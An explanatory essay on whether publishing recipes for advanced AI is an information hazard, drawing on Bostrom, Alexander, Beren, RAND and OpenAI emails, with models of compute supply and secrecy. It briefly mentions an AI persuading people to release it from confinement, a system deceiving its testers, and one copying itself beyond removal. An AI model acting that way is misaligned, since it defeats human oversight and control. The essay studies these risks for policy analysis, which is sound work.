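# Information hazards from publishing recipes for advanced AI, and how compute availability changes them

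## What are a recipe for advanced AI and an information hazard?

A recipe for advanced AI is the technical knowledge that would let someone with enough computing power and data build a given AI system. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI believe that certain recipes are information hazards, or soon will be, and that whoever finds one should keep it secret, since careless or hostile people could use it as easily as anyone else. Others doubt that such secrets would last, or think secrecy would do more harm than good. The disagreement depends largely on hardware, because publishing a recipe that needs more computing power than anyone owns has very different effects from publishing one that thousands of organisations could use the same week.

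### Information hazards

The usual definition comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information could do harm directly or help someone to do it. This excludes harm from false information, such as a report that a carcinogenic drug is safe. Bostrom does not weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and notes that a development can carry some risk and still deserve vigorous pursuit. People in AI safety often shorten the term to "infohazard". On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the entry on the word comes with a caution that excessive control of information has its own dangers.

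Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information is transmitted. Of the six forms he lists, three are most directly relevant to AI.

A data hazard is a risk created by spreading specific, detailed information. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The AI equivalent would be the full training code for a powerful system, including its settings and data-preparation code. A competent team with the right hardware could run it without working out much for itself.

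An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous to spread even without detailed instructions. Bostrom suggests that the general idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible. Suppose an AI company announces that a certain approach to training works, and publishes nothing else. Rivals who were dividing their effort among ten approaches now know which one to fund. A company that keeps its code secret but demonstrates its product may therefore reveal much of what it meant to protect.

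An attention hazard can arise even when every relevant fact is already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm has an enormous number of possibilities to search through, and pointing out the most promising one shortens the search. In AI, a warning might do this. For example, a respected safety researcher might write that a neglected older paper contains the missing step towards general intelligence, and beg people not to build on it. Trying to suppress an idea can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. It is therefore awkward to argue in public about whether a particular recipe is dangerous, since doing so draws attention to the recipe.

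In Bostrom's catalogue, knowledge of how to build advanced AI belongs under "development hazard". Progress in a field creates new capabilities, and these can have bad consequences even if no particular enemy is waiting to exploit them. The leading example is the basic physics that laid the foundations for the atomic bomb, much of it the work of people who had become physicists for the joy of discovery. A well-meaning reader could likewise cause harm by using a recipe for advanced AI to build something that nobody can control. Bostrom's separate entry for "artificial intelligence hazard" covers what a very capable program might do through its own ingenuity, such as persuading people to release it from confinement.

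### What a recipe contains

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions containing billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer tunes those numbers on examples until the function gives useful outputs. The tuned numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without training it themselves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report it wrote with the research institute RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode an AI's "core intelligence".

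The recipe is what developers had to know to produce the network's weights. It includes the architecture, meaning the layout of the function, and the training procedure, which specifies what the network has to predict, what earns it a reward, and how the computer adjusts the weights after each batch of examples. It also includes how the data is prepared, where choices about what to filter out can change the result considerably, and settings such as the size of the network and the amount of training text, which developers often find through expensive trial and error. The rest is engineering know-how, some of it in code and some only in people's heads, about spreading the work over thousands of chips and rescuing unstable runs.

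A single item of this kind is an algorithmic insight. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on how to protect such knowledge, define algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make AI systems materially better, for example by getting more out of the same compute, raising the quality of the results or making a model easier to deploy. They group the insights by the stage at which they apply:

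- Insights for the main training run include new architectures and better ways of cleaning data. One well-known example is the "Chinchilla" finding, that for a fixed amount of computing many developers would do better with a smaller network and more data.
- Post-training insights improve a model after that run, typically at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the sort they prefer.
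- Insights for inference and deployment make a finished model cheaper to run, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision, or draw better answers from it.

The definition leaves out compute, raw datasets, the weights themselves and general knowledge that is already public, such as backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight. A recipe does include public knowledge, because nobody could build a system from the new parts alone. Most of its many insights are old and freely available, so the secret portion of even a very powerful recipe might be small. Some insights fit into a few sentences of conversation, while an end-to-end training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Some are also visible from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.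 Outsiders could easily notice this concept and reverse-engineer it, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Reasoning models are among the clearest examples in AI of Bostrom's idea hazard, whatever one thinks of the harm.

A thief with the weights of a leading model has a working system at once and can adapt it, but has only that system. Someone with the recipe can build the model, improve on it and build its successors, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider certain insights more valuable strategically than any single model. However, the recipe is of little direct use to anyone who lacks the compute, data or engineers to carry it out, though they might still sell it to someone better equipped. Access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the techniques in its recipe.

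Public debate about "open" AI is mostly about weights. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) observes that most models called open let users download their weights for free, while training a large language model takes considerable hardware that people outside the big laboratories may struggle to get. The free download need not include the training code or data.

A recipe mainly saves its reader the work of finding out which methods succeed. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Analysts have put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two figures measure different things, and hardware outlasts any one project, so comparing them does not show how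 much the research cost. Still, a team that starts with a good recipe can skip many of the failed experiments and go more or less straight to the final run.

A complete recipe for general intelligence, meaning a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, is hypothetical, and nobody has published one. Partial recipes appear every week in research papers and in the technical reports that accompany new models. The RAND report lists dozens of published techniques, including the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Nearly everyone accepts publishing most such work, and the argument for secrecy is clearest for the complete recipe. But a complete recipe would presumably be built from partial ones, and researchers may have no good way of telling whether a paper adds one more modest improvement or supplies the last missing part.

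### Compute, and the difference between training and running

Compute is computing power. The word can refer to a stock of chips or to the number of operations that those chips perform. Researchers count the operations in FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations per second.)

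Training a model takes vastly more compute than running it once. A common rule of thumb gives the amounts for a standard language model with N weights. Such models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies and adds roughly once per weight, which comes to 2N FLOP. Training on a token costs about three times as much, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each weight. For D tokens of training text, then:

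training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

running compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so the training run uses about as much compute as 30 billion answers. If each AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one chip would take about 475 years to train the model, and 10,000 chips would take a little over two weeks.

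After training ends, the same 10,000 chips can run the model. By the same arithmetic, they could produce 20 million tokens per second, enough for a million copies writing 20 tokens per second each. Memory limits would lower the number, but the order of magnitude explains a claim that recurs in this literature. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) predicts that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of instances of it at once. For somebody who has only the recipe, the training run is the main obstacle, and anyone who completes it will probably have enough hardware to run the model on a large scale.

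The amount of compute that a capability requires can fall over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two reasons why the cost of training a model to a given performance falls: chips get cheaper, and better algorithms need fewer FLOP to reach the same capability. The second is called algorithmic progress. A figure such as 6 × 10^24 FLOP therefore describes a particular recipe, and someone may later find one that reaches the same capability with fewer FLOP.

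### Hardware bottleneck and compute overhang

In a hardware bottleneck, people know the recipe, but few, if any, have enough compute to use it. If a mathematician published a method that was certain to produce general intelligence but required 10^29 FLOP, a million of the chips in the example above would need about eight years to run it. People would have years to study and debate the method before anyone could carry it out.

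In a compute overhang, enough compute already exists for many groups to use the recipe as soon as it is published. Suppose the method needed only 10^22 FLOP. A hundred chips could do that computation in about three days, and many universities and mid-sized companies own or can rent that many. The first general intelligence might be running within a week of publication, and others might soon follow.

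In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about a talk given with Carl Shulman, Sandberg (2010) argued that if hardware is what limits AI, the first human-level system will run on roughly the largest machine its builders can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving in the meantime, and there will be a "hardware overhang" when the software arrives. *Hardware overhang* (AI Impacts, 2018), an entry on an AI forecasting website, defines the term as many writers now do, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software.

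That definition concerns running the systems. A published recipe comes without weights, so its readers must train a system before they can run it, and few actors might be able to do that even if hardware for running models were plentiful. From here on, "compute overhang" therefore means enough compute to both train and run a system using the recipe.

Other writers use "compute overhang" differently. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers were using several definitions, and advises people to avoid the term or define it each time. When the author asked friends what it meant, they most often said that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this definition is useless because very little hardware would suffice with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about hardware has no meaning until one specifies the methods. Tying the term to a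 particular recipe avoids this problem. The post prefers to use the term to mean that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs.

"Overhang" also comes up in debates about whether to pause AI development. A reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog raises the worry that chips would keep getting cheaper and more plentiful during a pause while nobody trained larger models, so that ending the pause would bring a sudden jump. Those chips could put a particular recipe within many people's reach, but an overhang in the sense used here does not require a pause. Better software can also create one. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that software improvements can raise performance on existing hardware, without the delays of physical manufacturing. Enough of them could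 turn a bottleneck into an overhang without any new chips.

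## What is the case for withholding a recipe?

In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others announced OpenAI, a research organisation that promised to share its work with everyone. Altman told an interviewer that its AI would be open source, so that no single company would control the only powerful system. Six days later the blogger Scott Alexander argued in his essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that the plan could be disastrous.

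Alexander imagines a well-meaning elite in the 1920s that worries one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. Its physicists find a design that needs no uranium and that anyone could build from the parts of a Model T engine, but a small mistake in assembly would blow up half the world. The elite prevents a monopoly by sending instructions to every household, and within a week assembly mistakes destroy the whole world.

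The case for withholding a recipe for advanced AI rests on five premises:

1. Anyone who has the recipe and enough compute can build the system.
2. An unsafe version is easier to build than a safe one.
3. If many actors can build it, some of them will be careless or hostile.
4. The harm from an unsafe version may be irreversible.
5. Nobody can undo publication.

If all five premises are true, publishing the recipe permanently gives the least careful people the opportunity to do irreversible harm. Whoever has the recipe should therefore keep it private, at least until a safe version of the AI is about as easy to build. This conclusion also assumes that others would not soon rediscover the recipe and that the delay is worth more than the benefits of openness, and either assumption could be false even if all five premises are true.

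### Many small steps

A complete recipe satisfies the first premise by definition, but it is less clear that anything a researcher might publish would be complete. Papers leave out much of the engineering know-how, so a reader with plenty of chips may still fail to reproduce the result.

Some critics go further and doubt that AI has decisive secrets. In almost every field, progress comes from many people building on one another's results. Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, argues that people in AI safety instead hold a "great man" theory of science, in which one genius solves the whole problem. Beren points out that most advances in machine learning since 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet appeared, came from a wide network of academics and companies. If that pattern continues, there may never be a single discovery worth hiding, and a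 researcher who withholds one small improvement will barely change when advanced AI arrives.

The best reply is that one organisation can hold the whole recipe even if many people can discover its parts. A leading AI company collects thousands of small improvements, some public and some its own, discards the ones that fail, and combines the rest into a working pipeline. Publishing that pipeline would reveal all of the steps at once and show that they work together. Discoveries also vary enormously in importance. Claude Shannon worked out most of the central results of information theory more or less alone, and Beren accepts that a few researchers have far more impact than the rest. Beren also makes an exception for a technique that speeds up training a hundredfold, saying that anyone who stumbles on one should generally not share it.

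Publishing the parts one at a time can matter too. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper, gives a toy model in which building advanced AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability p, and a group of n researchers has found it with probability q:

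p = 1 − e^(−ry)

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

The chance of having all k ideas is p^k for the loner and q^k for the group. Suppose p is 10%, the group has 50 members and the system needs five ideas. Then q is about 99.5%. The group has a 97% chance of having all five ideas, and the loner has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If other people publish four of the five, the loner needs only the last one, and the loner's chance rises to 10%.

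None of the four published ideas was a recipe, yet together they improved the loner's odds ten-thousandfold. Bostrom says the model is too simple to be realistic, and real ideas are neither independent nor equally hard to find. Still, the model shows why the "many small steps" objection is stronger for some publications than for others. The objection is a good reason not to worry much about an ordinary paper, but it gives little reason to think that releasing a full pipeline, or a long series of ordinary papers, would be harmless.

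### Safe and unsafe versions

Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* describes AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system until confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves time. Alexander had hoped that Dr. Good would have an advantage because the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good. Publishing the basic principles before the safety work is finished would undercut that advantage, since Dr. Amoral could download them and start immediately.

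Bostrom describes two ways in which making an AI safe could put its developer at a disadvantage. The safety work may take extra time, such as six months after the rest of the system is finished. It may also reduce performance, for example by making a safe AI run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept either and stay ahead, at least for a while.

The premise is weaker than it sounds for today's systems, because much of the work that makes a language model safer also makes it more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, turned erratic text predictors into assistants that people would pay for. A company that skipped this step would save some money but have a worse product. The premise is more plausible for a future system capable of deceiving its testers, because such a system might look fine to a builder who had skipped the difficult safety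 work. The recipe's contents also matter, because even a careless reader might use a reliable safety method if it were included and cost little.

OpenAI's founders discussed this premise in private. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted emailed Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and linked to Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded the email to three colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered within the hour. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation drawn largely from the later lawsuit between Musk and Altman, reproduces the exchange.

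Sutskever answered that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build unsafe AI, if safe AI is harder to build and there is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from modest abilities to far beyond human ones. He concluded, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

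OpenAI (2024) released the email in March 2024, after Musk sued the company, as evidence that he had never taken the mission to include open-sourcing general AI. Other messages in the *OpenAI Email Archives* suggest that the founders planned for exceptions to openness from the start. In November 2015, before the launch, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity".

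On Sutskever's account, the recipe is dangerous only if an unscrupulous reader also has a very large stock of chips. He does not specify in the email how much hardware would be "overwhelming". In a July 2017 email that OpenAI also later released, he estimated that general AI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. At anything near that price, the danger would come from governments and very large companies rather than terrorist cells. A better recipe would lower the price, so more people could afford to misuse it.

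### Careless and hostile builders

The third premise is almost certainly true if enough actors can follow the recipe. Some people would use destructive technology even at great cost to themselves, and many more would underestimate the danger. Carelessness is probably the bigger problem, because it is much more common than malice and careless builders may be well funded.

Altman responded to this concern in 2015 by arguing that most people are good and that a world with many AIs could restrain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing would counteract a single dominant AI. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports a similar argument from today's defenders of open model weights, who say that criminals will get powerful models anyway and that law-abiding people can use open ones to defend themselves.

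This works fairly well for crimes such as hacking, where defenders can use the same tools to find and fix vulnerabilities. It works less well if builders cannot control the AIs they build. Bostrom observes that AIs made from one published template may all share the same flaw, in which case having many of them provides little protection. Competition among AIs would also not necessarily benefit humans, just as competition among many *Homo sapiens* did not help the other hominid species.

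Bostrom's main concern is that publishing a recipe can make careful developers act less responsibly, even if no malicious actor ever reads it. If everyone has the same algorithms, no one is far ahead, and a leader who stops for six months to install safeguards may lose the lead to someone who doesn't. Having more teams near the front also makes it harder for them to reach agreement and more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

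Bostrom does not conclude that AI developers should keep everything secret. The paper treats several kinds of openness separately:

| What developers share | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas, algorithms and source code | Beneficial in the near term. Close to the arrival of advanced AI, likely to make the race tighter and more dangerous |
| Data | Much like source code, with added privacy concerns. Many datasets are of little use for general research |
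| Safety techniques and analysis of risks | "Unambiguously good", provided that little else leaks out with them |
| Current capabilities and expected progress | Mixed. Society can prepare better, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally welcome, since rivals who trust one another have less reason to rush |

A recipe belongs in the first row, where the assessment changes with time. If advanced AI is far off, anything published now would probably have spread anyway before the final stage, so openness today does little harm. A laboratory could in principle publish freely at first and stop later, which is roughly what Sutskever proposed. But Bostrom notes that one of the main reasons to favour openness is to reassure the world that nobody will monopolise AI, and a policy that a laboratory can reverse whenever it likes gives little reassurance.

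Bostrom reasons that once everyone has the algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data. Compute is spread fairly widely, money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent. If hardware is the limiting factor, openness would therefore tend to favour those who are already rich and powerful. The effect could be the opposite in a hardware overhang, where enough compute already exists and only the software is missing. Whoever adds the last idea to those already published could then set off the transition, and that might be a small group or even one person. In 2017 Bostrom thought it unclear whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck.

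### Harm that nobody can reverse

People usually learn to handle a dangerous technology by having accidents with it. They can't learn this way if they can't recover from the first serious accident, so irreversibility matters a great deal to the case for withholding a recipe.

Alexander defends withholding a recipe by arguing that a hard takeoff is likely. Evolution took millions of years to get from cow-like intelligence to early humans, but humans then got from spears to nuclear weapons in very little time, so the gap between a mediocre mind and a formidable one may be small. Engineers might cross it by adding more simulated neurons. They would then have no time to notice and fix a fault in a weak system before it became too strong to correct. Alexander concedes that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, OpenAI's open approach makes the most sense.

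Alexander's essay illustrates a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. So far AI has improved more gradually, through years of successive models that the whole world could watch, which counts against the most abrupt version of his scenario. A sudden jump is still possible later, and slow progress would not by itself make the harm reversible. A system that took ten years to develop could still be impossible to remove once it had copied itself widely.

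Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a more general version of the worry, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. He adds that we cannot put a ball back, because we cannot un-invent a technology.

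Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world GDP that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation if they could. Under those conditions, a technology that was sufficiently destructive and easy to use would lead to devastation. The more destructive a single use is, the less easy the technology needs to be. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident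 that it is false.

The paper's main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Suppose that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in 1933 and wants to keep it secret. Few other physicists will stop publishing related work unless he explains the danger, but explaining it lets more people in on the secret. A government could shut every physics department, but then thousands of idle physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Bostrom expects the secret to get out sooner or later, "probably sooner".

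This example supports advocates' claim that publication can be catastrophic and permanent, but it also suggests that secrecy would fail in the case where it mattered most. Secrecy could still delay the catastrophe, which would be valuable if people used the time to develop a defence. A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, so knowing the principle is not enough. Whether compute can be a similar barrier for AI depends on how much of it a recipe needs.

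### One publisher is enough

Any single holder of a recipe can publish it, and the others cannot take it back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such situations lead to too much publication even if every holder cares only about the common good. They call this effect the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that N groups hold a recipe which would do more harm than good if published. Each group judges the matter independently, and each has a probability p of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The recipe stays private only if all of them get it right, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one group publishes is therefore

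P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly publishing, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With two groups, it would be 19%. To keep that chance to 10% with ten groups, each would need an error rate of about 1%.

Bostrom and colleagues get a similar result from a model in which each agent estimates the value of an action with a random error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about even. This happens even though no agent is biased or selfish, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and the highest estimate in a large group tends to be too high.

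The 65% figure is correct only if the groups make their mistakes independently. Real laboratories read the same papers, hire from the same universities and consult many of the same experts, so their mistakes will often coincide. If all ten always reached the same judgement, the risk would be only 10%. The risk for any real set of groups is probably between 10% and 65%. But counting groups may understate the number of potential publishers, since even a laboratory with a firm policy of secrecy has employees who could leak.

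One remedy is to talk to the other holders, but the discussion could itself spread the information. Bostrom and colleagues propose another that requires no communication. Before acting, each agent should imagine that it is the most optimistic and that all the others have decided against acting, then ask whether acting still looks wise. In one of their examples, the true value of acting and the agents' errors in estimating it each have a standard deviation of 1. A sole agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but the threshold should rise to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four. Their general rule, the principle of conformity, is that agents should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the curse.

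The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides and the group acts too rarely. A laboratory that gave every senior researcher a veto over publication would suppress a good deal of harmless and useful work. The curse is therefore a reason for caution only where anyone can publish and nobody can stop them, which is the usual position among rival groups.

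### Which ideas to keep quiet about

Some people in AI safety want researchers to withhold not just complete recipes but almost any idea about AI, including ideas meant to make it safer, because far more people are trying to make AI powerful than are trying to make it safe, and both groups can read the same papers. For example, a better understanding of how a neural network works inside may help someone improve it before it helps anyone control it. Discussing an idea can still be an attention hazard even if the idea is already public. They want each author to ask whether a paper helps safety more than capability, and they expect the answer to be no nearly every time.

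A ban broad enough to cover safety papers is open to a simple arithmetical objection. Suppose that ten people work on capability for every one who works on safety, and that they are equally talented. If all the safety researchers switched to capability work, they would speed it up by about 10%, and their safety papers presumably speed it up by less than that. If a ban on publishing those papers halved the rate of safety research, it would do more harm than good unless the papers were unusually helpful to capability or of very little use for safety. Some advocates believe the papers are of very little use for safety, and think that most of what passes for safety research is capability research under another name. Anyone who disagrees with them has little reason to accept such a broad ban. The five premises don't support it either, since hardly any safety paper enables a reader to build a dangerous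 system.

Another objection is that researchers who think they have had a dangerous idea are usually wrong about it, according to Beren. Many times, when someone shared such a secret, Beren recognised an idea that had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. Beren gives several reasons for this. People who fear an idea don't look it up, because they don't intend to pursue it, and they don't test it, because testing would be capability research. They also don't show it to critics, who might have told them that it was old or wrong. Failed experiments rarely get published, so an apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that several PhD students tried without success. People also gain status from a reputation for having dangerous secrets, and no one can check whether the secrets are dangerous.

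Beren would call an idea hazardous only on strong evidence that it:

- advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference;
- works on real systems at scale;
- is not already reasonably well known in the field;
- has no implications for safety that would justify sharing it.

Beren relies on personal experience and gives no count of false alarms, but the explanation is plausible. It applies mostly to individuals with untested ideas. A company that has trained a large model with a new method and seen it outperform the old one knows that the method works, and could pass all four tests. Such a company is also much more likely than a lone researcher to have anything resembling a recipe.

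For an individual, the best reply to Beren is that keeping quiet about a bad idea loses almost nothing, while publishing a truly dangerous one might do great harm, so some caution could be sensible even if 99 feared ideas in 100 are duds. Beren's rule also requires evidence at scale before withholding an idea. People without much compute cannot get that evidence, so the rule would leave them free to publish an idea that a better-equipped reader could then try out. But this reply covers only the occasional scare. If a whole community keeps quiet about everything that worries it, the lost feedback adds up, and its members never find out which of their fears were justified. They could at least search the literature before deciding, which gives nothing away and, if Beren is right, would end many of the scares.

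## How does the supply of compute change the effect of publishing?

Sutskever's 2016 warning about openness depended on how much hardware a reader has. When hardware is too scarce to run a recipe, publishing it may even help, because people can study the danger before anyone can create it. They have no time to do so in a compute overhang, when enough hardware to run the recipe already exists.

### A model with two dates

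A simple model makes the comparison more exact. Some of its assumptions are plainly false, but it illustrates what a publisher would need to know about hardware.

Suppose a laboratory has just found a recipe for a dangerous system. Let H be the number of years until some actor has enough compute to use it, so H is zero in a compute overhang. Let R be the number of years until others find or obtain the recipe if the laboratory keeps it secret. Assume that the laboratory never uses the recipe itself, that whoever rediscovers it makes it public, and that somebody uses a public recipe as soon as any actor has enough compute.

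If the laboratory publishes now, first use comes in year H. If it keeps the recipe secret, the first user must wait for both the hardware and the recipe, so first use comes in year max(H, R), the later of the two.

Preparation time is the period between the recipe becoming known and its first use. During this period, people can study this particular danger and build safeguards against it. After publication, it lasts H years. Under secrecy, it starts only in year R and lasts max(H, R) − R years, which is zero if the hardware arrives before the recipe becomes known.

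| H | R | First use after publication | First use under secrecy | Preparation after publication | Preparation under secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Year 5 | Year 5 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 0 | 3 | Now | Year 3 | None | None |
| 5 | 9 | Year 5 | Year 9 | 5 years | None |

With H = 5 and R = 3, publishing does not make first use happen sooner, because everyone has to wait five years for the hardware. But it increases preparation time from two years to five, so secrecy would be a mistake.

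With H = 0 and R = 3, publishing brings first use forward by three years and gives nobody time to prepare. Secrecy gives no preparation time either, since somebody uses the recipe as soon as it gets out. But secrecy does allow three more years of ordinary safety research, even if the researchers don't know what is coming.

The choice is harder with H = 5 and R = 9. Publishing makes first use happen four years earlier, but it also increases preparation time from zero to five years.

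In general, if the recipe would otherwise stay secret for R years and the hardware shortage will last H years, publishing makes advanced AI arrive R − H years sooner when R is larger than H, and otherwise doesn't change when it arrives. Publishing also adds H or R years of preparation time, whichever is smaller. It therefore looks best when the hardware is a long way off and others would take nearly as long to find the recipe.

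To decide the third case, one has to compare a year of delay with a year of preparation. Suppose that any year before first use is worth 1, and that knowing the recipe adds b to the value of that year. Publication then gives 5 × (1 + b), and secrecy gives 9. Publication is better if b is above 0.8. For any case in which R is larger than H, the condition is

b > R/H − 1

If knowing the recipe doubles the value of a year (b = 1), the laboratory should publish whenever R is less than twice H.

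Nobody has measured b, but it could be small. People who have a recipe but not the hardware cannot build the full system and examine it. They can train small versions, but Pilz and colleagues note that language models sometimes acquire an ability, such as adding three-digit numbers, after only a small increase in compute. A small version might therefore lack the behaviour that makes the full system dangerous. Bostrom argues that researchers would probably share safety work anyway, so general openness about AI would speed up other work more than safety work. But a recipe for a system quite unlike existing ones could save safety researchers years of work on the wrong kind of system. I expect b to be larger for such a recipe than for one that describes a bigger version of a familiar model.

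A laboratory will also be unsure about H, and relying on an average estimate can mislead it. Suppose R is 3, and H is equally likely to be 0 or 5. At the average H of 2.5, publishing shortens the delay by half a year and adds two and a half years of preparation, so it seems worthwhile if b is above 0.2. But if H is 0, publishing shortens the delay by three years and adds no preparation, and if H is 5, it leaves the delay unchanged and adds three years of preparation. Averaged over these two cases, publishing shortens the delay by a year and a half and adds a year and a half of preparation, so it is worthwhile only if b is above 1.

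### How the wait for hardware can shrink

H depends on how much more compute the recipe needs than people have, and on how fast they close that gap. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010. If that trend continues, a recipe that needs 1,000 times as much compute as the largest run will come within reach after ten doublings, or about five years.

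Those five years are fixed in the model, but publication could shorten them. A credible demonstration that 1,000 times more compute would produce general intelligence would be a strong reason to buy chips. If the resulting boom cut the doubling time from six months to four, ten doublings would take three years and four months instead of five years.

Secrecy would only delay the boom. If others rediscover the recipe in year 3 and publish it, the remaining four doublings take 16 months at the faster rate. First use then comes after four years and four months, with 16 months of preparation. Publishing now would bring first use forward by one year and add two years of preparation, whereas in the original version of this case publishing had no downside.

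Money can speed up the supply of chips only to a limited extent. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) observes that laboratories that bought every available chip would get an immediate boost from training bigger models. They would have to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips before the next boost, and would need new factories for the one after that.

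Better methods can shorten the wait too. Once a recipe is public, anyone can look for a way to carry it out with less compute, including people who could never get enough compute for the original. Cutting the compute needed by a factor of ten would remove a little over three doublings from the wait, or about 20 months at one doubling every six months.

The supply of compute also keeps growing while a recipe is secret, so a late leak leaves less time to react than an early one. For example, training a model with a secret recipe might take a year on today's largest cluster. If the largest cluster is eight times as big in eighteen months, the same training run would then take about six weeks.

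The economist Li Gan (2026) finds a similar effect in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models two countries that agree to pause AI development. If the country that is behind cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up in secret, which gives the other country time to notice and respond. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, a country that started cheating two years later would need only 5.74 months. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. These figures depend on assumed values for each country's gains and costs. A leaked recipe could leave even less warning, because the cheating country in Gan's model still has research to do, whereas someone with a complete recipe mostly has to train the system.

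The model also favours secrecy by assuming that a rediscovered recipe becomes public. Whoever rediscovers it may keep it secret too, and the public might then learn of it only when somebody uses it. With H = 5 and R = 3, preparation time under secrecy would then be zero instead of two years.

### The number of actors who can use it

Nobody can undo publication, so a shortage of compute only delays the hazard, and the number of people who can create it keeps growing after someone first uses the recipe.

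Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this growth. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model to a given level of performance as the cost of doing so falls. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that an actor whose budget stays the same can train a better model each year.

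The paper follows an imaginary "Capability X" as it spreads. Large compute investors, who spend heavily to advance the frontier, reach it first. Companies with substantial but smaller budgets come next. Eventually academics, small groups and individuals can train a model that has it. By then the large investors usually have more advanced capabilities, because the performance effect has helped them too.

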